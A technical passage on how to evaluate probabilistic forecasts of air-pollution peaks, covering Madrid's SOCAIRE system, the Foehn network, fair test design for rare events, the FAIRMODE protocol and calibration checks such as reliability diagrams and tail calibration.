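Treating stations as independent can make the estimated probability of a peak too low or too high. Madrid's north-western zone has two stations. If each has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold in a given hour, independence implies a 4% chance that both do, but the true probability could be as high as 20%. The central zone has ten stations. If each has a 20% chance, independence implies a 62% chance that at least two exceed the threshold, but if all ten always move together, the chance is only 20%. Multiplying station probabilities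 could therefore lead the city, on the same evening, to ignore a real risk in the north-west and restrict traffic over an exaggerated one in the centre.

SOCAIRE deals with this by simulation. Its forecasts for individual stations come from a neural network that uses recent pollution, weather forecasts and the CAMS forecast, followed by a regression that corrects for holidays, school terms and recent errors. After estimating the 99 percentiles, the system takes these steps:

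1. For each station and hour, it converts the percentiles into a smooth curve linking every concentration to a position on a standard normal distribution. A measurement equal to the forecast median has position 0, and one at the 97.7th percentile has position 2.
2. It finds the positions of past measurements within their own forecasts, and estimates how these are correlated between stations in the same hour and from one hour to the next.
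3. It draws random positions with the same correlations for all 24 stations, hour by hour, and converts them back into concentrations. Each draw is one possible version of the next 48 hours.
4. It repeats this many times and counts the share of versions that satisfy the protocol's rule.

If 120 out of 1,000 versions have two stations in the same zone above 180 for two hours in a row, the probability of a pre-warning under that criterion is 12%. City staff see the results as three rings. The outer ring shows the probability for each station, the middle ring for each of the five zones, and the centre for the whole city.

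This statistical technique for joining separate distributions is called a *copula*. De Medrano and colleagues had to simplify theirs because 24 stations and 48 hours give 1,152 values to correlate with each other, and even ten years of forecasts would give a poor estimate of those correlations. They keep only the correlations within an hour and between neighbouring hours, for which one year is enough.

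That seems reasonable for a rule about two consecutive hours, but two other choices could each make SOCAIRE's probabilities of joint peaks too low, even if its station forecasts are perfect. First, it uses the same correlations every day, although concentrations at different stations may well rise and fall together more closely in stagnant air. Second, its normal copula links extreme values only weakly, so the simulated stations behave more as if they were independent as the threshold rises. An evaluator should therefore test the zone and city probabilities directly.

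De Medrano and colleagues say that the city figure comes from the probabilities for the five zones. If it uses nothing else, it misses pre-warnings caused by three stations in three different zones. These would be easy to count in the simulated versions.

SOCAIRE's published accuracy figures for NO2 measure the central forecast for each station, and de Medrano and colleagues themselves call such measures unfit for judging probabilities. The root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 14.9 µg/m³ for SOCAIRE, against 23.5 for CAMS and 26.4 for a benchmark based on recent values and seasonal patterns.

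SOCAIRE's regression also includes an input for days when restrictions are in force, which can only lower the forecast. An official deciding on a ban needs the probability of a peak if the city does nothing. If the forecast already assumes the ban, that probability will be too low. The evaluator should record whether the system's probability assumes restrictions.

Physical ensembles need no copula, because each member is a complete simulation, consistent across stations and hours. The forecaster can apply the rule to each member and count how many meet it. Whether a generative network's members are consistent in this way depends on its training. Each of Foehn's members is a coherent map, so it can show two neighbourhoods passing a threshold on the same day. But Kheder and colleagues trained it to forecast each day separately from the start day, so nothing in the training links a member's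 map for Tuesday to its map for Wednesday. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how Google's weather model GenCast instead generates one time step, then uses the result as input for the next. A rule like Madrid's second scenario can depend on two polluted days in a row, so a forecaster would need members whose days are linked in this way.

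## Building a fair test when peaks are rare

An evaluator judges a system that forecasts peak probabilities by comparing its past forecasts with what the stations measured. A year contains so few peaks that luck can easily decide which of two systems looks better, so the design of the test matters as much as the score.

### How few peaks a year contains

If the threshold is the 99.7th percentile of a station's hourly concentrations, the station exceeds it in 0.3% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 26 hours. At four hours per polluted evening, that is six or seven evenings, which may all fall within a few spells of still air. A model that gets the weather wrong for one spell will probably get most of the hours in that spell wrong, so the 26 hours should not be counted as 26 separate tests.

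Even ten independent peaks are weak evidence of a forecast's detection rate. If the forecast detects 4 of 10, its observed rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69% (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples). If the ten peaks form five two-day episodes, and the forecast catches or misses each episode whole, the sample is effectively 2 detections out of 5, and the interval widens to between 12% and 77%. Detecting 40 of 100 independent peaks would narrow it to between 31% and 50%, but collecting 100 peaks would take a decade at ten a year.

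Comparing two forecasts is no easier. If one detects four of ten peaks and the other detects the same four plus two more, they differ on only two peaks. Even if the forecasts were equally good and a coin toss decided which one detected each of those two peaks, the same forecast would detect both half the time.

Adding stations helps less than one might expect, because the same still air covers them all. When twenty stations exceed the threshold on the same evening, they mostly repeat a single test of the weather forecast.

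### Choosing the test period and splitting the data

The number of episodes varies a lot from year to year, so the test should cover several years. In Madrid, a test covering only 2022 might have contained no NO2 peaks.

The evaluator should also train and test the model on separate calendar periods, with a gap of at least several days between them, because forecasts reach days ahead and use recent measurements as inputs. If hours are instead assigned at random, 19:00 on a polluted Tuesday can end up in the training data and 20:00 in the test data. The model has then already learned from the episode it is supposed to predict.

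Kheder and colleagues split their data by year when they built Foehn, the generative network for PM2.5. They trained it on 2017 to 2020, used 2021 to choose between versions and kept 2022 for the test. Using separate years for choosing and testing is important when peaks are rare. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that each detect 40% of peaks in the long run, and picks the best on a test year with ten peaks. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one detects seven or more. The developer would then report a detection rate of at least 70% for a system whose real rate is 40%.

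A single test year still contains few peaks. A developer can test on more of them by moving the split forward one year at a time. The developer trains the model on data up to 2019 and tests it on 2020, then retrains it with 2020 included and tests it on 2021, and so on. Every forecast then uses only past data, and the evaluator can pool the peaks from all the test years.

Case studies need similar discipline. Kheder and colleagues chose theirs by rules fixed before they looked at any forecast of the cases. For example, they chose the day in 2022 when the world's population breathed the most PM2.5. This prevented them from picking their best forecasts. But cases chosen because the air was bad can't be used to estimate how often the system would have raised an alarm on a clean day.

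### Forecasts to compare against

A score means little until the evaluator knows what a simpler forecast would have scored. There are three useful references:

- *Persistence* repeats the latest measurement.
- *Climatology* gives the usual value, or the usual frequency of peaks, for the place and time of year.
- The operational model is whatever the authority would use otherwise.

A persistence forecast, which repeats the previous day's outcome, can detect many peaks without anticipating the start of any episode. Suppose a year has ten peak days in five two-day episodes. Persistence misses the first day of each episode, gets the second day right and raises a false alarm on the day after. It detects 5 of the 10 peaks, more than the forecast in the earlier example. The evaluator should therefore report results for the first days of episodes separately, since persistence can't detect any of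 them and the authority most needs warning of them.

The reference also needs the same lead time as the forecast. A forecast issued this morning for tomorrow can use complete days of measurements only up to yesterday, so persistence has to predict yesterday's value for tomorrow. In the example, it would then detect no peaks.

Both references are easy to turn into probabilities. In that year, a peak followed 5 of the 10 peak days and 5 of the 355 other days, so the persistence forecast is 50% after a peak day and 1.4% after any other day. The simplest climatology forecast is 2.7% every day. The persistence forecast is much harder to beat. In a real test, the evaluator should estimate these frequencies from earlier years.

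Comparing forecasts with climatology, the seasonal average, shows how much they add. At European stations in 2022, Foehn's root-mean-square error one day ahead was 9.8 µg/m³, about 8% lower than the CAMS forecast's 10.7. Climatology's error was 11.0, so the CAMS forecast was barely better than the seasonal average. Over all land, measured against estimated pollution maps, Foehn's advantage over climatology shrank from about a third one day ahead to 3% a week ahead.

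The test should also be fair to the operational model. Foehn uses data from the whole start day, so Kheder and colleagues compared it with the CAMS run from the following midnight, not the one from 24 hours earlier. They also scored all systems on the same stations and days. Their CRPS comparison is less even. CAMS gives a single value, so its CRPS equals its absolute error, and part of Foehn's lead (4.3 against 7.9 one day ahead) comes from forecasting a distribution. A stronger baseline would use CAMS's past errors to turn its forecast into a distribution.

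Lowering the threshold to get more peaks is risky, as *AQ Forecast in Emilia-Romagna, Italy* (Amorati and Stortini, 2024) shows. The region takes extra measures to cut emissions when it forecasts particle concentrations above 50 µg/m³. Amorati and Stortini compared the physical model's raw PM10 forecast with a version that a statistical model had corrected using measurements, and counted the stations where each did better than persistence.

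| Threshold (µg/m³) | Corrected forecast beats persistence | Raw forecast beats persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% of stations | 45% of stations |
| 45 | 55% | 55% |
| 40 | 61% | 61% |
| 35 | 77% | 59% |
| 30 | 86% | 30% |

At a threshold of 50 µg/m³, some stations had so few peaks that a handful of wrong forecasts greatly changed their results. At 30 µg/m³ there were more events and one forecasting method clearly performed best, but its advantage disappeared at the level where the region imposes restrictions. Results at lower thresholds are useful supporting evidence, but the evaluator should always report results at the official threshold beside them.

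### Using only what was available at the time

A test on past data is fair only if it uses inputs that were available when the forecaster would have issued the forecast. The most common mistake is to test a model with the weather that actually occurred, which no forecaster could have known. Since weather causes most peaks, this makes the model's results look far too good. The evaluator needs archived weather forecasts, and for Madrid's decision, only those that had arrived by about 10:00 on the day before the restriction.

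Foehn partly passes this check. For the days it predicts, it uses the weather forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued on the start day. But its weather data for the start day come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is published about five days late. An operational weather analysis could replace ERA5. The 1 km pollution maps, which are also published late, are harder to replace, and they give Foehn better information about the starting conditions than a forecaster would have had.

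Kheder and colleagues provide some evidence that the design works without this advantage. They retrained the model on a 40 km grid, using only inputs available in real time, and its error was 9% lower than Aurora's for forecasts three days ahead and 12% lower for five. However, they measured error against the CAMS analysis, a gridded estimate of pollution, rather than station measurements. Three days ahead, the retrained model was more accurate over 79% of the Earth's surface but only about half of the land, where people live. These results are stronger evidence for the method than for the 1 km forecasts.

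### Measuring uncertainty without breaking up episodes

Once the scores are in, the evaluator has to judge whether a difference between two systems could be luck. The usual tool is the *bootstrap*, which creates many alternative records by drawing at random from the real one. Drawing single hours would break up the episodes and make the evidence look stronger than it is, so the *block bootstrap* draws longer stretches:

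1. Divide the test period into blocks long enough to hold a typical episode, such as seven days. Blocks may overlap.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new record is as long as the original. Keep all stations together within each block.
3. Compute both systems' scores on this record, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

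Both systems should be scored on the same blocks so that an unusually difficult episode affects both scores. Kheder and colleagues used seven-day blocks and 10,000 repetitions. Four days ahead, Foehn's average error was 12% lower than that of the CAMS forecast, with an interval from 7% to 19%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

The method works less well for peaks. If all of a year's peaks fall in three of its 52 weeks, about 5% of the new records will contain no peak, leaving the detection rate undefined. If the forecast caught all three episodes, every other record will show a detection rate of 100%, and the interval will have no width. Wilson's formula for 3 out of 3 gives 44% to 100%, which describes the uncertainty from three episodes far better. No resampling method can add kinds of episodes that the test period didn't contain.

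### The FAIRMODE protocol

The closest thing to a standard European test comes from FAIRMODE, a network of air quality modellers and users that the European Environment Agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre launched in 2007. *A standardized methodology for the validation of air quality forecast applications (F-MQO)* (Vitali, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol and applies it to five forecasting systems. The protocol's benchmark is persistence, which Meleux called the worst acceptable model in an earlier FAIRMODE presentation, *Cross-cutting activities*.

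The main test uses daily values, such as the highest hourly NO2 or the average PM10. For each station, the evaluator divides the forecast's root-mean-square error by that of persistence. A system passes if at least 90% of stations have a ratio of 1 or less. Vitali and colleagues treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient.

The test is more lenient than a direct comparison with persistence, because it adds the measurement uncertainty to persistence's error. FAIRMODE's *fmf_eval*, the specification for a software version of the protocol, gives the formulas. Suppose NO2 peaked at 150 µg/m³ yesterday and 180 today. Persistence is wrong by 30, but with the protocol's original settings the uncertainty of a reading of 150 is about 37, so the test counts persistence's error as about 67. A model that forecast 120 for today would be wrong by 60, twice as much as persistence, but would still score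 better. With newer settings based on the 2024 directive, the uncertainty is about 23 and the counted error about 53, so the same model would score worse than persistence.

Most of the systems passed. Vitali and colleagues report detailed results for three physical models, covering Europe, Portugal, and the Po Valley with Slovenia. All three passed for ozone, and the two smaller-scale models passed for PM10. The Europe-wide model narrowly failed for PM10, but passed once the researchers removed the Turkish stations, some of which had recorded implausibly high values. Excluding bad measurements is sensible, but the evaluator should set the exclusion rule before seeing which models fail.

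Predicting peaks was much harder. When Vitali and colleagues scored the models on whether they predicted threshold exceedances, the models did worse than persistence at more than half of the stations, apart from a few cases, mainly in the Po Valley. The models were generally better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting peaks, especially for PM10. A system can therefore pass the main test and still be less useful than yesterday's measurement for deciding on a restriction.

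The ratio can also improve when a forecast gets worse, as it did for a statistical system for Ireland. Between the forecast for the current day and the one for two days later, the system's errors grew slightly, but those of persistence grew faster. Vitali and colleagues could see this because the protocol also compares the forecast's error with measurement uncertainty alone.

The protocol uses a single value for each day, so it does not evaluate probabilities. A probabilistic system would have to provide one number, such as its median, and the test would ignore the rest of the distribution. The protocol also sets no pass mark for predicting exceedances.

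FAIRMODE has since revised the protocol without filling either gap. Its *WG3 session Forecast* (February 2024) described persistence as "very difficult to beat" on exceedances and proposed omitting that comparison by default. This would hide the result an authority most needs, and reporting the first days of episodes separately seems better. The same presentation outlined a future three-tier test in which a system would have to beat persistence in the first tier, also catch episodes in the second, and also predict the right air quality index levels in the third.

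That October, *Status of WG3 activities* (Piersanti, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reported on trials of the newer uncertainty settings in four countries. They made little difference in Poland, but they changed Portugal's ozone result from a pass to a fail with the same forecasts. Norwegian modellers found the PM2.5 test still too easy, because some forecasts passed even though a plot showed that they agreed poorly with the measurements.

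In March 2025, FAIRMODE (2025) was still looking for exceedance criteria. The network's new guidance, issued in 2026, still leaves both the exceedance pass mark and the scoring of probabilities unresolved, according to *fmf_eval*. FAIRMODE's *Quality control indicators for AQ forecasts (Work Group 3)*, a page last updated on 30 March 2026, lists the tiered approach as still to be discussed. Amorati and Stortini tried some standard checks on their region's exceedance probabilities but left open whether probabilistic forecasts are worthwhile for episode warnings. An evaluator can use the FAIRMODE ratio as a first test but has to build a separate one for the probabilities.

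### How the choice of truth can reverse a ranking

The evaluator also has to choose which data to treat as the truth. Stations measure the air directly, but only in a few places. Gridded maps provide estimates everywhere, but a model trained on a map will tend to share its errors.

Foehn's results on extreme days show how much this matters. Kheder and colleagues defined an extreme day as one above the local 99th percentile and scored detection with the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), a measure for rare events where higher is better. When forecasts were checked against the estimated maps, Foehn beat the CAMS forecast and Aurora in every region, and detected extremes four days ahead as well as the CAMS forecast did one day ahead. Kheder and colleagues then repeated the test with station measurements, using two thresholds: the 99th percentile of the map's values at the station's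 location from 2017 to 2020, and the 99th percentile of the station's own measurements in 2022.

| Threshold | Lead time | Foehn | CAMS forecast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the map | 1 day | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| From the map | 4 days | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| From the station | 1 day | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | about 0.45 |
| From the station | 2 days or more | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Foehn wins clearly with the map's thresholds, but with the stations' own thresholds it only ties one day ahead and loses from the second day on.

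For example, suppose a station measures 50 µg/m³ on one day and 60 on the next. A smooth model forecasts 45 on both days, and a more variable one forecasts 35 and then 58. With a threshold of 40, both days are extreme, and the smooth model detects both while the variable model detects only the second. With a threshold of 55, only the second day is extreme, and only the variable model detects it. Something similar may explain Foehn's reversal, because the test used the average of its ensemble members, which is smoother than any single member and can miss peaks when forecasting several days ahead. Foehn's exceedance probabilities might do better, but the test didn't use them.

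With the map's thresholds, persistence did better than all three systems. Forecasting from the station's measurement on the start day scored 0.73 one day ahead and 0.47 four days ahead. This may be partly because some stations regularly measure more than the map shows. They would often exceed the map's threshold, and that day's measurement would identify them. Foehn could add most where there is no station, because persistence can't be used there, but a city like Madrid has many stations.

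These scores also rest on few events per station. Kheder and colleagues issued forecasts every second day of 2022, so a threshold at each station's own 99th percentile leaves only about two extreme days per station at each lead time. The large number of stations only partly makes up for this.

Testing forecasts against station measurements doesn't guarantee an independent test either. Kheder and colleagues never trained Foehn on station data, but the maps it learned from had been fitted to about 9,500 stations, including the Chinese, European and US networks. Foehn's advantage is largest in China, where the maps match the stations almost exactly, though the other models' overestimates of Chinese haze also contribute. In India, where the maps are on average 5.9 µg/m³ too low, Foehn is 10.9 µg/m³ too low and no more accurate than the other models. When a model incorporates measurements, the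 European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1208* (2026) requires states to validate it using only measurements it did not use. The rule covers models that assess air quality, not forecasts, but it would be a good rule for forecasts too.

The official rule for restrictions already specifies the threshold and the stations. A local 99th percentile can be far below any level at which the authority would act.

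### When a restriction changes the outcome

Even a perfect station record can mislead if the authority acted on the forecasts, because a restriction that works can make a correct alarm look false. Suppose NO2 would reach 185 µg/m³ tomorrow evening, the threshold is 180, and the forecast leads the city to restrict traffic. If the restriction cuts the concentration by 5%, the station measures 176 and the record shows a false alarm. (The 5% is only for illustration, as measured effects vary.)

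If a restriction lowers pollution by 5%, any peak that would have been between 180 and about 189 without it disappears from the record. Suppose a system raises 20 alarms, the city acts on all of them, and 12 would have been peaks without a restriction. If four of those 12 fall in that range, the evaluator counts 8 hits and 12 false alarms, so the share of correct alarms drops from 60% to 40%. A more effective restriction would make the forecasts look worse. Missed peaks stay in the record because the city did nothing on those days.

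One remedy is to model what would have happened without the restriction. If the restriction cut NO2 by 5%, dividing 176 by 0.95 gives 185, which is a peak. But if it cut NO2 by only 2%, the result is just under 180, and the alarm was false. The evaluator should repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate of the effect.

The evaluator should also score the forecast that the official had before making the decision, not a later run that included the restriction. The later run might match the measured value of 176 exactly, but that wouldn't show whether the restriction was needed. Even when the evaluator scores the earlier forecast, the measured value still reflects any effect of the restriction.

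Finally, the evaluator should flag every restricted day. Madrid's published file of measures is useful for this, though it is unsuitable as a list of peaks. It is better to keep the flagged days and report a range than to delete them. If the city acts on every alarm, deleting them removes all the hits and false alarms and leaves only misses and quiet days, so the detection rate falls to zero. In the example, a restricted day with a measurement between 171 and 180 could have been a peak without the restrictions. There are four such days, and the share of correct alarms is 40% if they all count as false alarms and 60% if they all count as hits.

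### Falling emissions

A longer test period contains more peaks, but the older ones occurred when the city's traffic was different. Pack reported in *Copernicus report finds European air quality improving despite pollution episodes* (2026) that most air quality indicators in Europe are still improving as emissions fall. A model trained on more polluted years will tend to forecast too many peaks unless its inputs reflect the change.

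A modest fall in pollution can greatly reduce the chance of a peak. In the wide forecast from the previous section, the median was 130 µg/m³ and the chance of exceeding 180 was about 18%. If cleaner vehicles cut all concentrations by 20%, the median falls to 104 and the chance to about 6%. A model that did not account for the change would still give about 18%, three times too high.

Drift also affects the reference forecasts. A climatology based on older, more polluted years is easy to beat, so a new model can seem skilful merely because it was trained on more recent data. Moving the split forward year by year helps with both problems if the evaluator also updates the climatology each time. The evaluator should show the results for each year before pooling them. If the forecast probabilities are about right in the early years but too high in the later ones, the older peaks can still help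 to compare models, but the authority shouldn't rely on the pooled results to decide what a 30% forecast means today.

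## Checking calibration, especially near the threshold

A forecasting system is calibrated if peaks happen about 30% of the time when it gives them a 30% chance. An authority that restricts traffic above a certain probability relies on calibration. If the true chance of a peak is 18% and the forecast gives 3%, the authority will do nothing on a day when it meant to act. The usual checks catch many such errors, but they average over all days, so a system can pass them while its probabilities are badly wrong on the few days when a peak is likely.

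### Reliability diagrams

To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator groups past forecasts by their exceedance probability. The horizontal axis shows each group's average forecast, and the vertical axis shows how often a peak followed. The points of a calibrated system lie close to the diagonal. Peaks were more frequent than forecast if a point lies above the diagonal, and less frequent if it lies below.

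Suppose a system has issued only three different probabilities over 1,000 days.

| Forecast | Days | Peaks expected | Peaks observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 18 | 2% |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 3 | 15% |
| All days | 1,000 | 29 | 29 | 2.9% |

The forecast and observed totals of peaks match exactly, but a peak followed only 15% of the forecasts that gave a 60% probability. An authority that restricts traffic when the forecast probability reaches 50% would have done so on 20 days, 17 of them unnecessarily. Twenty days is a small sample, but the 95% interval for the observed frequency is 5% to 36%, which is still below 60%.

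A reliability diagram can also reveal the mistake of treating hours or stations as independent. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) compares two ways of turning hourly rain forecasts into six-hourly ones. Treating the hours as independent gave probabilities that were mostly too high. A neural network did better, but some of its probabilities were too low. In one group of 80% forecasts, rain passed the threshold 88% of the time.

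Real forecasts take many different values, so the evaluator has to choose how to group them. Most peak probabilities are close to zero, so groups with equal numbers of forecasts would lump the rare high probabilities together. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) avoids this by limiting each group to a range of at most 10 percentage points. It also plots each group at its average forecast rather than its midpoint. If the forecasts in a group from 0 to 10% average 1%, plotting the group at 5% would make a calibrated system appear to forecast five times too many peaks.

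The number of groups matters too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 groups. Their solution lets the data set the groups, on the assumption that peaks never become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. The method is called isotonic regression. Take five days with forecasts of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60%, and peaks on the days with 10% and 60%:

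1. Sort the days by forecast and write 1 for a peak and 0 for no peak: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. Where a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average: 0, ½, ½, 0, 1.
3. Continue until the values never fall, averaging over the whole group each time: 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1.

The forecasts of 10, 20 and 30% now form one group, with an observed frequency of 33%. Applied to the Niamey data, the method shows that it rained on 12.5% of the days when a leading weather ensemble gave a chance of rain between 17% and 38%.

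Dimitriadis and his co-authors also add a band showing how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. They simulate outcomes as if every forecast probability were correct, redraw the curve many times and keep the middle 90%. The band matters most for high probabilities. For example, 20 calibrated forecasts of 30% could easily be followed by anything from 2 to 10 peaks. The simulation treats cases as independent, so the band will be too narrow for hourly pollution data, and a curve just outside it is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

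### Histograms of forecast percentiles

A reliability diagram checks one threshold at a time, while a PIT (probability integral transform) histogram checks the whole predictive distribution. For each forecast, the evaluator finds the percentile at which the measurement fell. In the earlier forecast with a median of 130 µg/m³ and a log standard deviation of 0.35, a measurement of 204 µg/m³ falls at the 90th percentile. The evaluator then counts how many measurements fell in each tenth of their forecast distributions. If the system is calibrated, each tenth holds about 10% of the measurements.

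| Fault | PIT histogram | Reliability diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts too low | Tallest bars on the right | Points above the diagonal |
| Forecasts too high | Tallest bars on the left | Points below the diagonal |
| Distributions too narrow | Tallest bars at both ends | Above the diagonal at low probabilities, below it at high ones |
| Distributions too wide | Tallest bars in the middle | Below the diagonal at low probabilities, above it at high ones |

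Ensemble forecasts are often too narrow. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) describes a 50-member wind ensemble for Germany whose range should have contained 96% of measurements but contained 43%.

### Spread, error and sharpness

The spread-skill ratio, a quicker check for ensembles, divides the typical spread of the members by the typical error of their average. A ratio of 1 suggests the spread is about right, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is half as large as it should be. The average of a small ensemble is noisy, so a perfect four-member ensemble has a raw ratio of about 0.89. The evaluator has to correct for this before comparing the ratio with 1.

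Kheder and colleagues report that Foehn's ratio in 2021, the validation year, was initially 0.51 one day ahead and 0.43 a week ahead. Fine-tuning the network on the CRPS raised these to 0.92 and 0.82. In 2022, the test year, the ratio was between 0.96 and 0.99 at every lead time. The fine-tuning increased the error of the ensemble average by only 2%.

These are good results, but the errors are calculated against estimated pollution maps. The maps have a typical error of 11.2 µg/m³ at European stations, so an ensemble that is wide enough for the maps may be too narrow for station measurements. The ratio also doesn't test whether the forecast gives the right probability of exceeding a particular threshold. During the July 2022 wildfires in south-western France, Foehn's forecast five days ahead showed a zone of likely exceedance five times larger than the one on the maps. A reliability diagram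 at that threshold could show whether such probabilities are generally too high, which a single episode can't establish.

In *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting*, Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to forecast particle levels a day ahead at four stations in Trondheim, Norway. They counted how often the measurement fell inside the 95% interval and found large differences between methods.

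| Method | How it expresses uncertainty | Share inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Learns a distribution for each internal weight | 90–99% |
| Deep ensemble | Combines ten separately trained networks | 57–77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random parts of one network on each run | 55–72% |

The Bayesian networks did better partly because their intervals were wider. For PM10 at the Elgeseter station, their intervals averaged 25 µg/m³, about twice the width of the other models' intervals. The test covered only January 2020, when pollution was mostly low. Good interval coverage also didn't mean that a model could detect peaks. At the E6-Tiller station, 92% of PM10 measurements fell inside the Bayesian network's intervals, but a Bayesian network trained to predict exceedances there detected none.

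Forecasters could always improve coverage by widening their distributions, so sharpness matters too. The usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, and *Radar Maxima* (2025) applies this to heavy rain. If a city has 30 peaks in 1,000 days, a forecast of 3% every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous days from others. A forecast of 25% on 100 days and about 0.6% on the other 900 can be just as well calibrated. With that second forecast, an authority that restricts traffic when the probability reaches 10% would do so on 100 days and cover about 25 of the 30 peaks.

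### How a narrow distribution changes the decision

The harm from a narrow distribution depends on the probability at which the authority acts. Take the evening with a median forecast of 130 µg/m³ and a threshold of 180, and suppose that the true log standard deviation is 0.35 but the model uses half of that. The threshold is then 1.86 standard deviations above the median instead of 0.93, and the forecast chance of a peak drops from 18% to about 3%. The same calculation for other medians gives:

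| Median forecast (µg/m³) | True chance of passing 180 | Forecast chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 115 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 130 | 18% | 3% |
| 144 | 26% | 10% |
| 180 | 50% | 50% |
| 210 | 67% | 81% |

An authority that should act at a 10% chance should do so once the median reaches about 115. With the narrow distribution, it waits until the median reaches 144, when the true chance is already 26%. An authority that acts at 50% would be unaffected, because the forecast chance reaches 50% when the median reaches the threshold, however wide the distribution is. The error therefore matters most when a restriction costs little compared with the harm it prevents, because it then makes sense to act on a low probability.

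### Why average calibration is not enough

If every day's distribution were half as wide as it should be, the standard checks would reveal it. Only 59% of measurements would fall inside the 90% interval, and the highest and lowest tenths of the PIT histogram would each hold 26%.

The fault is much harder to see if it affects only the days that matter. Suppose the distributions are right on 19 days out of 20 and half as wide as they should be on the other day, when the air is still. The 90% interval then contains 88% of all measurements, which looks fine. Averaging over all days can also hide the problem in the spread-skill ratio. If the spread is always 10 µg/m³, but the typical error is 6 on half the days and 13 on the rest, the ratio is 0.99.

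Checking only the evenings when a peak occurred makes even perfect forecasts look poorly calibrated. Suppose a forecast has a median of 130 µg/m³ and a correct log standard deviation of 0.35, so its 90% interval ends at 231 µg/m³. About 18% of such evenings exceed the peak threshold of 180 µg/m³ and 5% exceed 231 µg/m³, so the measurement lies above the interval on 28% of the evenings with a peak. Coverage on those evenings is therefore 72% instead of 90%.

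This makes a recent result for AI weather models, on which pollution forecasts increasingly depend, harder to interpret. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models and found that coverage was always worse on extremes than overall. They selected the extreme days by the observed weather, so some of the gap would appear even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Their finding that the ensembles were mostly too narrow over all days doesn't have this problem.

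An evaluator should group days by something known in advance, such as the forecast probability, the season or the forecast wind speed.

### Tail calibration

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) offer a fairer way to test forecasts at the top of the distribution. They check separately whether peaks are as frequent and as severe as forecast.

To check whether the forecasts predict the right number of peaks, the evaluator divides the number of observed peaks by the sum of the exceedance probabilities. If a year's probabilities add up to 6 expected peaks and the station records 15, the ratio is 2.5, and the probabilities are far too low on average.

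To check severity, the evaluator takes only the part of each distribution above the threshold and finds the measurement's percentile within it. With the correct width in the example above, the chance of passing 180 is 17.6% and the chance of passing 200 is 10.9%, so a measurement of 200 lies at the 38th percentile of the values above 180. With half the width, the chances are 3.1% and 0.7%, and the same measurement lies at the 78th percentile. If most measured peaks fall at high percentiles, the system underestimates how bad peaks get. This matters in Madrid because the protocol has further levels at 200 and 400 µg/m³.

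Allen and his co-authors tried these checks on rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected one weather ensemble in two ways, with a logistic curve and with a generalised extreme value curve, which gives very high values more probability. Both versions looked reliable overall, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better. But the logistic version gave too little probability to the heaviest rain, while the generalised extreme value version was calibrated there too. An evaluator who relied on the usual checks could have chosen the worse forecast for extremes. The lognormal curves that some forecasters fit to NO2 need the same test.

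The occurrence ratio is also an average, so it can hide errors. In the 1,000-day record above it is exactly 1, even though the 60% forecasts were badly wrong. An authority needs threshold calibration, which means that users can take the forecast probability for any threshold at face value (*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, 2023). A flat PIT histogram doesn't guarantee this. The evaluator should therefore draw a reliability diagram at the official threshold and compute the occurrence ratio separately for still and windy days. The severity check is still necessary, because a forecast can get severity wrong even with a perfectly flat PIT histogram and correct exceedance probabilities. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) constructs such a case.

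### Recalibrating the probabilities

When a system's errors are consistent, the forecaster can correct its probabilities without rebuilding the system. Isotonic regression does this by replacing each forecast probability with the observed frequency from the reliability curve. If peaks followed 18% of past forecasts that gave a 3% probability, the forecaster issues 18% the next time the system gives 3%.

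*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the corrected forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit the curve, but this doesn't guarantee calibration next winter. With few peaks, the fit can be absurd. In the five-day example, it would turn every 60% forecast into a certainty. The method also works less well if peaks don't become steadily more frequent as the forecast probability rises, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). And it can't separate days that had the same forecast. If a model gives 3% both on a windy evening with a true chance of 1% and on a still one with a true chance of 18%, both will get the same corrected value, somewhere in between.

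A simpler correction may be more stable when peaks are rare. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) uses regression to adjust the centre and width of the whole forecast distribution, so ordinary days also help to estimate the correction. *Calibrating the CAMS European multi-model air quality forecasts* (2022) applies EMOS to Europe's air quality ensemble and describes the technique as still at an early stage for air pollution. The probabilities in the tail still depend on the type of distribution the forecaster chooses.

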